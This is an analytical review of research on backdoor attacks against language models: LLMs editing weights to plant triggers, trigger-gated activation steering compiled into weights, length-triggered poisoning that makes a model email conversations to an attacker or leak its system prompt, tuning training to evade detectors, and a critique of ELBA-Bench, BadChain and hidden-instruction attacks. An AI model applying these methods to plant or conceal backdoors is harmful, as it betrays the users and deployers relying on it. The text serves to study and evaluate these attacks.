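Training changes weights using examples, and BadEdit, the weight-editing attack in *BackdoorLLM*, still needs a few. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) asked whether an LLM could work out the change without examples of the task, using only a model's weights and a plain-language description of the trigger and the target. The LLM could inspect and alter the weights, but it couldn't run the model it was editing or compute gradients, which indicate how a change in each weight affects the loss. The researchers tested the edited model afterwards and gave the LLM no feedback.

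Five LLMs each edited three models: a network with about 235,000 parameters that classifies handwritten digits, an image classifier with 11 million (ResNet-18), and a language model with 494 million (Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct) that sorted news articles into four topics. The table gives the results in percent. The ASR excludes inputs that already belong to the target class.

| Editor | ASR, digits | ASR, images | Clean accuracy, images | ASR, news | Clean accuracy, news |
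|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before editing) | 0.58 | 1.29 | 91.96 | 0.94 | 94.79 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 100 | 90.53 | 100 | 94.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 83.54 | 0.88 | 94.45 |
| Kimi-V3 | 100 | 100 | 85.83 | 0.94 | 80.73 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100 | 100 | 69.47 | 3.45 | 75.52 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100 | 1.29 | 91.60 | 0.99 | 94.75 |

The edits worked in ten of the fifteen pairings, but only GPT-6 Astra succeeded with the language model. This count doesn't give the chance that a new request would succeed, because Wang and colleagues evaluated models that the editors had returned and have no complete record of refusals, failed attempts or repeated requests. The ASR of 100% on 1,710 triggered news articles precisely measures one edited model.

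Successful edits could be very small. GPT-6 Astra changed six numbers in the digit classifier and left its clean accuracy at 94.99%. The trigger was a white patch in the corner of the image, where handwritten digits rarely reach, so an attacker can probably change the weights attached to those pixels with little effect on ordinary images. In the language model, GPT-6 Astra changed 119,300 weights, or 0.02% of the total. Fine-tuning the same model on poisoned data changed 99.84% of the weights and also gave an ASR of 100%, with a slightly lower clean accuracy of 94.02%.

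An edit that changes few weights can still damage a model's behavior on ordinary inputs. Of the four editors that backdoored the image classifier, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed the fewest weights and did the most damage. After its edit, the classifier gave the target label to 24.4% of ordinary images from other classes, up from 1.1%.

The news test also favoured the attacker. The trigger word always came at the end of the article, just before a fixed template, so an edit could rely on its position. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed doing this in notes it produced while editing, although its own edit failed. Wang and colleagues don't report what happens when the word appears elsewhere in the article. The model also only had to choose among four labels, which is much simpler than writing a harmful program or a slanted essay.

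Anyone who can write to a model's weights can usually fine-tune it too. For the 494-million-parameter model, poisoned fine-tuning needed less than 14 gigabytes of graphics memory and reached the same attack success rate. With the LLM editor, the attacker needs no training data and less expertise, but does need access to a very capable LLM that will do the work. The experiments don't measure how often a model would comply.

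### Steering a model while it runs

A firm that hosts a model for others can leave its weights as they are and alter its activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes for each input. At a chosen layer, the host's software replaces the activation vector h with

h′ = h + α · s(x) · v

Here v is a direction that makes the target behaviour more likely. A common way to find v is to average the activations for two kinds of prompt, such as those a model answers and those it refuses, and subtract one average from the other. α (alpha) sets how strongly v is applied, and s(x) equals 1 when the input x contains the trigger and 0 when it doesn't.

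Without the switch, the vector would affect every answer, and there would be no backdoor. The switch can be an ordinary text search in the host's software, like the one in the chat-template attack, so that untriggered prompts run exactly as they would on a clean system. Success then depends mainly on v and α. A small α may have no visible effect, while a very large one can garble the output, so the attacker can tune the ASR by adjusting α alone.

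Steering doesn't change the weight file, so a customer who compares the host's stored copy with the developer's published one will find them identical. Anyone who runs the published file elsewhere is safe from the attack. A host with this much control could also rewrite the user's prompt or the model's reply, which is simpler and may be more reliable. The reason to use steering instead is concealment, since it adds no text that could appear in a log of prompts.

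The attacker can also build the switch into the weights. Suppose that the layer multiplies h by a matrix W. The attacker replaces W with

W′ = W + v uᵀ,  so that  W′h = Wh + (u · h) v

If the attacker chooses the vector u so that u · h is zero for ordinary inputs and α for triggered ones, the edited matrix adds αv only when the trigger is present. This turns steering into a weight edit, which is distributed with the model file and doesn't require control of the host. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on this conversion, *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*. A null-space constraint requires the change to have no effect on a chosen set of ordinary activations. In practice, u · h is unlikely to be exactly zero for every ordinary input, so the edited model can have false triggers that a text search would avoid.

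### How far attackers can choose their success rate

An attacker who puts a backdoor into the weights can often add poisoned data or train longer until the ASR is high enough. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) measured how the ASR changes with the amount of poisoned data. Their attacker only supplies fine-tuning data, and the trigger is the length of the input. A language model encodes the position of every token, so it can learn to behave differently once a text passes a certain length, even if the text contains no unusual words.

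With 90 poisoned examples, the ASR averaged 91.4%, with a spread of 8.5 points. It levelled off near 100% when about 5% of the data was poisoned. On the main test, a news-sorting task, a clean model scored 25.0%, which is what a trigger with no effect scores when there are four classes of equal size and target-class articles are counted. If the 91.4% comes from the same task and the poisoned model labelled every target-class article correctly, its ASR on the other three classes was about (91.4 − 25) / 75, or 89%.

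Adding examples beyond 90 raises the average by less than nine points, but it also guards against an unlucky result, which matters to an attacker who gets only one training run by the victim.

Wen and colleagues also added correctly labelled examples that met the length condition and so contradicted the backdoor. When the trigger was one exact length, raising the number of these examples from 20 to 100 cut the ASR from 96.9% to 78.1%. When the trigger was any length above a threshold, the ASR fell only from 98.0% to 94.9%. A rare trigger avoids this effect, but if a trigger occurs naturally, a larger dataset will contain more clean examples of it, and the attacker may need more poison to outweigh them. The finding that 250 documents are enough at every scale may therefore hold only for triggers that ordinary text almost never contains.

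A natural trigger helps the attacker because users can set it off themselves. In one experiment, Wen and colleagues taught a model to respond to long conversations by writing a command that would email them to the attacker. The model did this in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 78% of longer ones. In other tests, the attack success rate also rose gradually around the target length. A model trained to reveal its system prompt at 64 tokens did so 15% of the time at 60 tokens and 55% at 63, and reached 100% only at 67.

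An attacker who runs the training can also adjust its intensity, or how strongly the model fits the poisoned examples. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* compares three levels of intensity on RoBERTa-base, a small classifier. It uses two datasets (film reviews and hate speech) and three kinds of trigger (a word, a sentence and a grammatical structure).

| Training | Share poisoned | Learning rate | When training stopped | ASR over the six combinations |
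|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | Once the ASR reached 70% | 74% to 91% |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | Once the ASR reached 70% | 75% to 98% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | At the 200th pass over the data | 100% in five, 75% in one |

Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 95%, so the attacker didn't have to give up ordinary performance to get a higher ASR. The conservative figures mostly reflect when the experimenters stopped training. More training would probably have raised the ASR, so it would be a mistake to rank that attack below another with an ASR of 95%. An exception was the grammatical trigger on film reviews, where the ASR was still only 75% after 200 passes. This suggests that some triggers have a limit that more training can't overcome.

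Stopping training early can help the attacker by making the backdoor harder to detect. The researchers tested three detection tools on the backdoored models and compared the results at each training intensity across 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and tool. Conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of the 18. In one case, a detector based on weight statistics went from catching all the backdoored models to catching none. An attacker who needs the backdoor to work only most of the time may well prefer an undetected backdoor with an ASR of 75% to a detectable one with an ASR of 100%.

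Attackers who write prompts can also tune their attacks, as Xiang and colleagues did with the share of poisoned demonstrations in BadChain. But they can't make the model better at the task or more likely to obey, whereas training can do both. Comparing the highest ASR of each kind of attack therefore favours the attacker with access to the weights, unless the comparison limits how much poisoned data and training that attacker can use.

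### How realistic the laboratory models are

One objection is that hardly anyone would deploy the models in these experiments. RoBERTa-base dates from 2019 and Llama-2-7B-Chat from 2023, and the pretraining study tested its 13-billion-parameter model without training it as an assistant. Experimenters typically fine-tune a model on one narrow dataset and test the trigger straight away, whereas a commercial developer puts a model through several further stages of training and tests it along the way.

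Collections of backdoored models for testing detectors have a related problem, in that unrealistic models make the defences look better than they are. The TrojAI competition generated 420 language models with learning rates and poisoning rates drawn from ordinary ranges. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* argues that such defaults make a backdoor effective and quick to train, while a real attacker would care more about hiding it. The detectors caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models in one round of the competition, but did much worse on some models trained at unusual intensities.

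The objection is partly wrong because people do use cheap fine-tuned models. Das and colleagues point out that people who download one from a public hub can see little of where it came from. A company that wants to sort its customers' messages may install a small model fine-tuned on one dataset, which is fairly close to the situation tested in the experiments on small classifiers.

These results are weaker evidence about the largest commercial models. The pretraining study removes one of the doubts by showing that a backdoor can form while a model trains on hundreds of billions of tokens of clean text. Its fine-tuning experiments also include GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model. But the backdoors planted in pretraining did not persist through later supervised fine-tuning, and those that worked in assistants came from poisoned fine-tuning data. The researchers acknowledge that they did not demonstrate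 an attack from start to finish.

A realistic test would also measure whether a victim would accept the model. The edits by GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both have an ASR of 100%, but they differ in how much they reduce clean accuracy. GPT-6 Astra's edit lowered the news classifier's accuracy by 0.3 points, which a buyer would be unlikely to notice. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's edit lowered the image classifier's accuracy by 22 points, and a buyer who ran any test at all would reject that model.

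Experimenters can attack the newest commercial models through prompts, as Chua and colleagues did with AKRASIA, but they can rarely alter those models' weights. Most trojaned-model experiments therefore use smaller and older open models. When attack success rates for prompt and weight attacks come from separate studies, the gap reflects the choice of model as well as the method of attack. Separating these effects requires testing both attacks on the same model.

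## ELBA-Bench: both kinds of attack on the same models

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ELBA-Bench*, ran prompt attacks and fine-tuning attacks on the same models and datasets. (This is not the Liu of the 2024 survey *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*.) The benchmark covers 12 attacks, 18 datasets and 12 models in over 1,300 experiments. In classification, parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) attacks score higher on average than attacks without fine-tuning. The paper's first key finding is that they "consistently outperform" those attacks, but one prompt attack matches or beats many of the PEFT attacks, and several scores in the tables are what a trigger with no effect would get.

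### What the benchmark compares

Five of the attacks do not change the weights. The instruction attack puts an instruction in the prompt to give the target label whenever a trigger word appears. ICLAttack, from *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, and an attack from *DecodingTrust* use poisoned demonstrations. BadChain adds its extra reasoning step, which Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to adapt to classification. PoisonedRAG adds false passages to the document store of a retrieval system.

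The other seven train a LoRA adapter or a QLoRA one, which works the same way but compresses the frozen base weights to 4 bits. They differ mainly in the trigger:

- BadNets, a text version of the 2017 image attack, adds one meaningless word to the end of the input.
- GBTL also adds one word, but finds it by a gradient search.
- UBA adds a short phrase, and TPLLM adds one sentence before the input and another after it.
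- CBA needs one word in the instruction and another in the input.
- VPI puts a phrase in the instruction.
- ITBA replaces the whole instruction with one of the attacker's.

On most tasks, the benchmark tests only one kind of attack, as the table shows. The eighteenth dataset supplies ordinary training examples.

| Task | Attacks without fine-tuning | PEFT attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2), spam (SMS), encyclopedia entries (DBpedia), news topics (AGNews) | 4 | 7 |
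| Hate speech (Twitter), emotions (Emotion) | 0 | 7 |
| Harmful requests, malicious code | 0 | 6 |
| Reasoning (six datasets) | BadChain only | 0 |
| Question answering (three datasets) | 4 | 0 |

The headline result therefore comes from four datasets. Liu and colleagues ran all eleven attacks on them with five open models, for 220 combinations of attack, dataset and model. For each PEFT attack, they trained for five epochs on 400 to 1,400 examples, 10% of them poisoned. They report one score per combination, with no measure of variation across repeated training runs.

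### Scores at chance level

The next table gives the ASRs on Llama-2-7B-Chat in percent. The last column is the average clean accuracy over the four datasets.

| Attack | Kind | SST-2 | SMS | DBpedia | AGNews | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction attack | Frozen | 100 | 100 | 50.43 | 97.60 | 78.7 |
| DecodingTrust | Frozen | 92.25 | 74.50 | 10.36 | 27.13 | 83.9 |
| BadChain | Frozen | 69.75 | 52.50 | 18.88 | 32.38 | 82.7 |
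| ICLAttack | Frozen | 43.50 | 74.00 | 10.64 | 22.50 | 78.1 |
| ITBA | PEFT | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.8 |
| GBTL | PEFT | 100 | 100 | 99.79 | 99.62 | 85.2 |
| UBA | PEFT | 81.50 | 100 | 99.50 | 98.38 | 88.2 |
| VPI | PEFT | 81.50 | 80.25 | 99.79 | 100 | 94.3 |
| CBA | PEFT | 55.25 | 95.00 | 100 | 99.75 | 95.4 |
| TPLLM | PEFT | 57.75 | 100 | 98.50 | 31.62 | 95.0 |
| BadNets | PEFT | 51.50 | 54.00 | 7.93 | 27.38 | 95.6 |

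The four datasets have 2, 2, 14 and 4 classes. If the classes are equal in size and the test includes inputs that already belong to the target class, a useless trigger would score 50%, 50%, 7.1% and 25%. The BadNets row may therefore not show that the attack half works on two datasets and works poorly on the others.

Liu and colleagues don't say so outright, but their test for false triggers seems to leave out the target class, while their ASR test seems to include it. The false-trigger test uses 200 film reviews, 200 text messages, 1,300 encyclopedia entries and 600 news articles, while the ASR test uses 400, 400, 1,400 and 800. If all classes are the same size, the ASR test has exactly one more class for each type of text.

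The percentages also fit the larger test sets. An ASR of 7.93% on DBpedia is 111 hits out of 1,400, and no whole number of hits out of 1,300 rounds to it. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the source of the instruction attack, also supports classes of equal size. It uses the same four datasets with balanced labels, and its baseline is one divided by the number of classes. The average text lengths in the two papers are identical, so Liu and colleagues probably started from the same selection.

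Those test sets make it possible to estimate how many of BadNets' hits came from outside the target class, assuming the model labelled every target-class input correctly. Each target-class input it mislabelled would raise the estimate by one.

| Dataset | Useless trigger | BadNets | Hits outside the target class | Mistakes without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50% | 51.50% | 6 of 200 | 25 of 400 |
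| SMS | 50% | 54.00% | 16 of 200 | 17 of 400 |
| DBpedia | 7.1% | 7.93% | 11 of 1,300 | 33 of 1,400 |
| AGNews | 25% | 27.38% | 19 of 600 | 39 of 800 |

On every dataset, the model's ordinary mistakes are enough to account for all the hits on inputs outside the target class. The backdoor failed on all of them, even on SST-2, where it scored 51.50%. Several other scores also reflect little or no effect from the trigger. CBA's 55.25% on SST-2 means that the trigger changed the model's answer on about one positive review in ten. Both demonstration attacks are near chance on DBpedia and AGNews, and BadChain is near chance on SMS.

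BadNets did work in other tests. On the same Llama model, it scored 99.00% on Twitter and 80.5% on Emotion. These look like real successes because both tests seem to exclude inputs already in the target class. False trigger rates on Twitter are as low as 4%, which would be impossible if half the test inputs were in that class. BadNets also reached 100% on AGNews with Llama-2-13B-Chat and on DBpedia with Mistral-7B. The same attack worked fully for some combinations of model and dataset and not at all for others. With 40 to 140 poisoned examples, these training runs may be near the point where a backdoor suddenly forms. Repeated runs would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

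An ASR of 100% can be just as misleading. GBTL had an ASR of 100% on SMS with Llama-2-7B-Chat, but its clean accuracy was 54.75%, when always giving the same answer would score 50%. On the 13-billion-parameter model, four PEFT attacks had an ASR of 100% on SMS and clean accuracies between 50.00% and 57.50%. These models had not learned to recognise spam, and most likely labelled nearly every message legitimate, which was the target label.

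Liu and colleagues report false trigger rates on SMS for Falcon-7B but not for the Llama models. Under GBTL, Falcon-7B had a clean accuracy of 53.75% and gave the target label to 86.5% of messages with a false trigger. They overlook this SMS result when they cite GBTL as an example of strong generalization, with about 95% clean accuracy on all four datasets.

### How consistent the advantage is

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the seven PEFT attacks have an average ASR of 82.8%, compared with 54.8% for the four frozen-model attacks. When every PEFT attack is compared with every frozen-model attack on each dataset, the PEFT attack has the higher ASR in 80 of 112 comparisons, the frozen-model attack in 26, and the two tie in six. The text of *ELBA-Bench* says PEFT attacks have an advantage "in the majority of scenarios", which is more accurate than its headline claim.

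Most of that advantage arises because the attacks that depend on demonstrations are weak. Against the instruction attack alone, the PEFT attacks win 11 comparisons, lose 11 and tie six. The instruction attack loses mainly on DBpedia. On SST-2 it beats five of the seven PEFT attacks and ties with GBTL and ITBA. The comparison with BadNets is especially direct, because both attacks use the same meaningless word as the trigger. That word changed every film review's label to the target when the prompt contained an instruction, but had no visible effect after fine-tuning on poisoned examples.

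The instruction attack works better on some models than on others. The table shows the attack's average ASR over the four datasets and the number of PEFT attacks with a lower average ASR on the same model.

| Model | Clean accuracy, instruction attack | ASR, instruction attack | PEFT attacks with a lower ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 86.3 | 96.6 | 6 of 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 83.1 | 93.0 | 3 of 7 |
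| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 78.7 | 87.0 | 2 of 7 |
| Vicuna-7B | 63.0 | 70.4 | 2 of 7 |
| Falcon-7B | 35.0 | 63.4 | 0 of 7 |

Models with lower clean accuracy also have lower ASR. A model that can't follow an ordinary classification prompt can't reliably follow a malicious rule in it either. Under the instruction attack, Falcon-7B labelled only 5.25% of untriggered film reviews correctly. Random guessing between two classes would do far better, so the model must usually have either written something other than the two labels or systematically reversed them. Fine-tuning removes this difficulty by teaching the model what an answer looks like. Five models are too few to establish the pattern firmly, but it suggests that the headline result depends on how well the chosen models follow instructions. The DBpedia results also fit this explanation. The instruction attack's ASR was 50.43% on the smaller Llama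 model and 86.57% on the larger one, and Zhang and colleagues measured at least 99.9% on GPT-3.5 with four other target labels.

ITBA is the only PEFT attack that the instruction attack never beats on these two Llama models. However, ITBA requires more access because its trigger is the instruction itself, so somebody has to both train the adapter and put the attacker's instruction in the prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this takes more control over instructions and makes the attack less covert.

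ITBA's instruction could also have some effect without any training. Liu and colleagues got the instruction by showing GPT-4 a set of reviews with reversed labels and asking it to guess what instruction had produced them. An instruction written that way may itself suggest wrong answers. Testing it on the untouched model would show how much the poisoned adapter adds, but *ELBA-Bench* has no such baseline for classification. GBTL needs the same check, because a gradient search could pick a word that pushes even the untouched model towards the target.

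Liu and colleagues combine clean accuracy and ASR into one score for ranking attacks:

Score = average of 1 / ( 0.3 / clean accuracy + 0.7 / ASR )

Averaged over models and datasets, ITBA scores highest, with 95.12 out of 100. The instruction attack scores 82.74, ahead of TPLLM at 73.29 and BadNets at 62.45, so even the benchmark's own ranking contradicts "consistently". The formula doesn't correct for chance, so the failed BadNets backdoor on SST-2 would still score about 60, because half of the reviews count as hits even when the trigger does nothing.

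Their ranking of models has a similar problem. GPT-3.5 has the lowest average ASR, at 64.43%, compared with 72.60% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. But the classification results for GPT-3.5 include only the four frozen-model attacks, while the Llama average also includes seven PEFT attacks. On the frozen-model attacks alone, Llama averages 54.8%, so GPT-3.5 appears to be the more vulnerable of the two, although its tests included a fifth dataset.

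### Clean accuracy and training on the task

The instruction attack seems to lower clean accuracy considerably. On SST-2, the Llama-2-7B-Chat model labelled 83.50% of untriggered reviews correctly under that attack and 93.00% after ITBA. The gap is wider on DBpedia, where the figures are 72.93% and 97.71%.

However, the two models differ in more than the attack. Nine tenths of the PEFT training data were correctly labelled examples of the task, so fine-tuning taught the model to classify film reviews or encyclopedia entries as well as planting the backdoor. The model under the instruction attack had no such training. For classification, *ELBA-Bench* reports no results for a clean prompt or for an adapter trained on clean data, so it can't show how much either attack reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

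Other results can substitute for them. Zhang and colleagues measured Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on the same four datasets with a harmless prompt. For the fine-tuned model, BadNets is an unintended control because its backdoor failed on all four datasets, which left the training close to ordinary fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Harmless prompt | Instruction attack | BadNets (failed backdoor) | ITBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
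| SST-2 | 78.5 | 83.5 | 93.8 | 93.0 |
| SMS | 80.0 | 79.5 | 95.8 | 97.3 |
| DBpedia | 72.0 | 72.9 | 97.6 | 97.7 |
| AGNews | 82.7 | 79.0 | 95.1 | 95.3 |
| Mean | 78.3 | 78.7 | 95.6 | 95.8 |

On average, neither attack reduced accuracy. The gap of about 17 points between them appears to come entirely from the task training. The comparison across papers is rough because the two groups tested different numbers of examples and may have worded their prompts differently, but these differences are unlikely to produce a gap that large.

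The gap still matters to a victim. Someone choosing between a prompt and a fine-tuned adapter would see that the adapter works much better and might therefore choose it, backdoor included. But the gap isn't evidence that prompt attacks damage a model more than poisoned training does.

Task training may also have raised or lowered the ASRs. A fine-tuned model is more likely to answer with a valid label, which would help an instruction attack on DBpedia. But it may also have learned to classify the text and be less influenced by the rest of the prompt, which would make the attack less effective. Liu and colleagues could have separated these effects by testing the malicious instruction on a cleanly fine-tuned model, so that both kinds of attack started from the same level of skill.

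### Triggers that fire too easily

For most PEFT attacks, Liu and colleagues also tested false triggers, which are inserted words or phrases that should not activate the backdoor. Some attacks with nearly perfect ASRs did badly on this test. Mistral-7B backdoored with CBA gave the target label to 100% of the false-trigger inputs in SMS, DBpedia and AGNews, though its clean accuracy on these datasets was 96% to 98%.

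CBA is designed to require two trigger words in two places, so that one word alone doesn't activate the backdoor. Since the model classified ordinary inputs correctly, it must have learned to react to something in the false trigger. Liu and colleagues don't describe the false trigger for each attack, but their formula places it in the instruction, where one of CBA's two words normally goes. Most likely, one word was enough to activate the backdoor. If so, the attack has a perfect ASR but lacks the protection against accidental activation that requiring two words was supposed to provide.

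UBA has a similar weakness on Emotion. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, its trigger phrase produced the target label in 99.00% of cases and false triggers produced it in 84.00%, so most of the effect didn't depend on the exact phrase. GBTL's single-word trigger was more selective, with rates of 97.75% for the real trigger and 13.25% for false ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that phrases and sentences are more prone to false activation than single words, but TPLLM, which uses two sentences, had a false activation rate of only 13.00% in the same test.

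ELBA-Bench reports no false trigger rates for ITBA or for any frozen-model attack, so the comparison is incomplete. On SMS, for example, ICLAttack's ASR was 74.00%, well above chance, but its clean accuracy was only 56.75%. The poisoned demonstrations may have pushed the model towards "legitimate" whether or not the trigger was present, and a false trigger rate would help show whether they did.

Two further tasks give clearer evidence that PEFT can plant a selective backdoor, although no frozen-model attack was tested on them. In one, the model should refuse harmful requests unless the trigger is present. The training set had 100 harmful requests with the trigger and an answer, 70 harmful requests with a refusal, and 330 ordinary instructions. After TPLLM, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a reported refusal rate of 97.5% and a compliance rate of 87.0%. Liu and colleagues define the refusal rate as covering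 triggered requests, but the two rates add up to more than 100%, so the refusals almost certainly came from requests without the trigger. TPLLM's backdoor was therefore strong, whereas VPI's ASR on the same task was only 14.75%.

In the other task, the model writes Python code, and an attack succeeds if the code contains a specific extra line. VPI scored 96.37% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the highest of the six attacks. Its original trigger, a topic, hardly worked on this task, so Liu and colleagues replaced it with a sentence telling the model to insert the line. An unmodified model might well follow the same instruction. Without testing that, we can't tell from the score whether fine-tuning planted a backdoor.

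### BadChain on reasoning problems

Liu and colleagues ran only one attack, BadChain, on the reasoning datasets. They used about a tenth of the original test questions, including 131 from GSM8K. The table gives their results, in percent, for two commercial models.

| Dataset | GPT-3.5 accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, attack | Planted step | GPT-4o accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, attack | Planted step |
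|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 57.25 | 4.58 | 79.39 | 72.52 | 4.58 | 80.15 |
| MATH | 38.98 | 28.81 | 16.95 | 66.53 | 56.15 | 30.82 |
| ASDiv | 82.78 | 36.84 | 55.50 | 87.56 | 81.82 | 88.04 |
| CSQA | 66.39 | 72.13 | 12.30 | 47.54 | 73.77 | 63.93 |
| StrategyQA | 67.25 | 48.47 | 90.39 | 82.97 | 82.53 | 100 |

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 solved 75 of the 131 problems with a clean prompt and six with the poisoned one, even though none of these questions was supposed to contain the trigger. When the trigger was present, it gave the target answer to 76. The simplest explanation is that the model still solved about as many problems as before but altered nearly all the results, with or without the trigger. Counting how often the planted step appeared on untriggered questions would confirm this, but Liu and colleagues don't report that count.

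On GSM8K, the planted rule took effect even without its trigger. Xiang and colleagues require a high ASR and only a small loss of clean accuracy, so the attack failed by their standard. It was closer to a standing instruction to give wrong answers, and the user would notice at once because almost every answer would be wrong.

Liu and colleagues also say that the attacker wants the model to perform well on clean inputs, but their formula for frozen-model attacks leaves this out. With C′ for the poisoned demonstrations, it has two conditions:

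f(x ⊕ t; θ) = y  and  f(C′, x ⊕ t; θ) = z

The trigger alone must leave the answer correct, and the trigger with the poisoned demonstrations must produce the target. The formula sets no condition on f(C′, x; θ), the model's answer to an ordinary question in the poisoned prompt. An attack that corrupts every answer under the poisoned prompt can therefore satisfy both conditions.

*ELBA-Bench* attributes the collapse on GSM8K to a prompt in which all the demonstrations were poisoned, leaving the model with no example of how to answer an ordinary question. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In Xiang and colleagues' own test with eight poisoned demonstrations, GPT-3.5 kept nearly all its accuracy, even though it produced the planted step in 79.2% of triggered answers, almost the same rate as in *ELBA-Bench*. The provider may have changed the model between the two studies, or the prompts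 may have differed in some other way.

Such a low figure could also be a measurement error, if the "clean" questions contained the trigger. In that case, accuracy and the rate of target answers on StrategyQA would add up to about 100%, as they did in *BackdoorLLM*. For GPT-4o they add up to 163%, so its clean questions must not have contained the trigger, yet its accuracy on GSM8K still collapsed. For GPT-3.5 the sum is 99.1%, which leaves some doubt about its figures.

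GPT-3.5 doesn't combine a high ASR with intact accuracy on any of the five datasets. Its accuracy held up on CSQA, but the planted step appeared in only 12.30% of answers. The backdoor worked well in GPT-4o on ASDiv and StrategyQA, where the planted step appeared in most or all triggered answers and accuracy fell little. GPT-4o's CSQA result is hard to use because accuracy rose by 26 points under attack. The 47.54% accuracy without an attack is probably too low, perhaps because of a problem with the prompt or with reading the answers.

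*ELBA-Bench* says BadChain outperforms other attacks on reasoning, but its reasoning tables include no other attacks. It also repeats the claim that stronger models are more vulnerable, but on GSM8K, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced the planted step in 83.21% of answers, slightly more often than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, although it solved only 22.90% of the problems with a clean prompt.

### Poisoned documents in question answering

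The question-answering tests use 100 questions from each of three datasets (NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO), all with short factual answers. A hit means that the model gave the wrong answer the attacker chose. The table gives the range of ASRs across nine models and the three datasets.

| Attack | Lowest ASR | Highest ASR |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 90% | 99% |
| DecodingTrust | 64% | 91% |
| Instruction attack | 41% | 97% |
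| ICLAttack | 12% | 72% |

A useless trigger should score close to zero here, since a model is unlikely to choose the attacker's wrong answer by accident. The instruction attack scored 53% against Llama-2-7B-Chat on NQ, so it succeeded on about half of the questions, although Liu and colleagues say it "fails completely". BadNets' similar score of 51.50% on SST-2 was not a success.

PoisonedRAG could use more relevant text than ICLAttack. It writes passages that the search component will find and that lead the model to the wrong answer. For ICLAttack, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write six sentences on the topic of each question, each ending with the trigger and the wrong answer, but told it not to repeat the question's meaning. Text that addresses the question is much more likely to change a model's answer than loosely related sentences are. The gap between the two attacks may therefore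 reflect the relevance of the poisoned text more than the value of poisoning a document store.

These tables report only the ASR, not clean accuracy or false trigger rates, so they don't show whether the systems still answered other questions correctly. They also include no PEFT attack, so they don't show whether PoisonedRAG's poisoned documents work better than a poisoned adapter. They do show that an attacker can reach 90% ASR on a range of models without changing their weights, which qualifies the headline finding about classification.

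The results don't support a claim about model size either. All 12 scores for Vicuna-13B are identical to those for Vicuna-33B, which is almost certainly a copying error. PoisonedRAG's score differs by at most five points between the two sizes of Llama 2. The instruction attack's score on MS-MARCO falls from 80% to 46% in the larger Llama 2 model, but on DBpedia the larger model followed the malicious instruction more often.

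## BadStyle: the same trigger through a hidden prompt and through fine-tuning

The instruction attack, the strongest frozen-model attack on classification in ELBA-Bench, comes from research on customised assistants. OpenAI and other companies let people customise a chatbot by describing in ordinary language what it should do, and then share it. OpenAI has said that users created over 3 million of these assistants. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the builder hides the malicious rule in the description.

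The victim is a developer who connects the assistant to an application without seeing the builder's instructions, which the platform hides to protect the builder's work. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) notes that this secrecy also makes it hard for users to check an assistant for a backdoor. The attacker needs only a builder's account. The platform controls the weights, so this attacker can't trojan the model.

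Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of trigger on six models: a meaningless word, a sentence that opens with a subordinate clause, and the topic of the text. With the word trigger, every model gave the target label to every triggered text message in a spam test. The sentence trigger had an ASR of 85% to 99.5% on GPT-4, but only 38% to 59% on Llama 2 7B when classifying text into DBpedia's 14 classes.

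The topic trigger adds nothing to the input. The assistant judges whether a text is positive or negative, and the hidden rule fixes the answer for one topic. On encyclopedia entries, the ASR was at least 89% for every model. When the trigger was any legitimate (non-spam) text message, Llama 2 scored 49.5% or 52.0%, depending on the target, which is about chance level for two answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in telling spam from legitimate messages, which the rule requires.

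They also tried the word trigger on tasks where the model writes text. The target was a fixed refusal for translation and summaries, and a fixed number for mathematics. Without the attack, the ASR was zero on all three tasks. With it, the ASRs in percent were:

| Task | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8×7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
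| Summaries | 62.5 | 27.5 | 37.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 51.0 | 12.0 | 8.5 | 86.5 | 94.0 | 91.5 |

The three open models followed the rule almost perfectly in translation but much less often in the other tasks, so a model's ASR on one task does not reliably predict its ASR on another. In a test closer to real use, Zhang and colleagues added a hidden rule to the published instructions of a writing assistant from OpenAI's store, but did not release the modified assistant. The ASR was 85% on 200 summaries. The overlap between ordinary summaries and reference summaries fell only from 0.374 to 0.372.

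Stating the rule explicitly seems to matter more than giving examples of it. On film reviews, poisoning two of four demonstrations and leaving the instructions clean gave ASRs of 39.5% to 53.0%, about what a trigger with no effect would give. The hidden rule gave 89.5% to 100%. Combining the two methods can lower the ASR. On product reviews, poisoning two of eight demonstrations alongside the hidden rule cut GPT-3.5's ASR from 99.2% to 47.8%, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

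### One target, two ways to plant it

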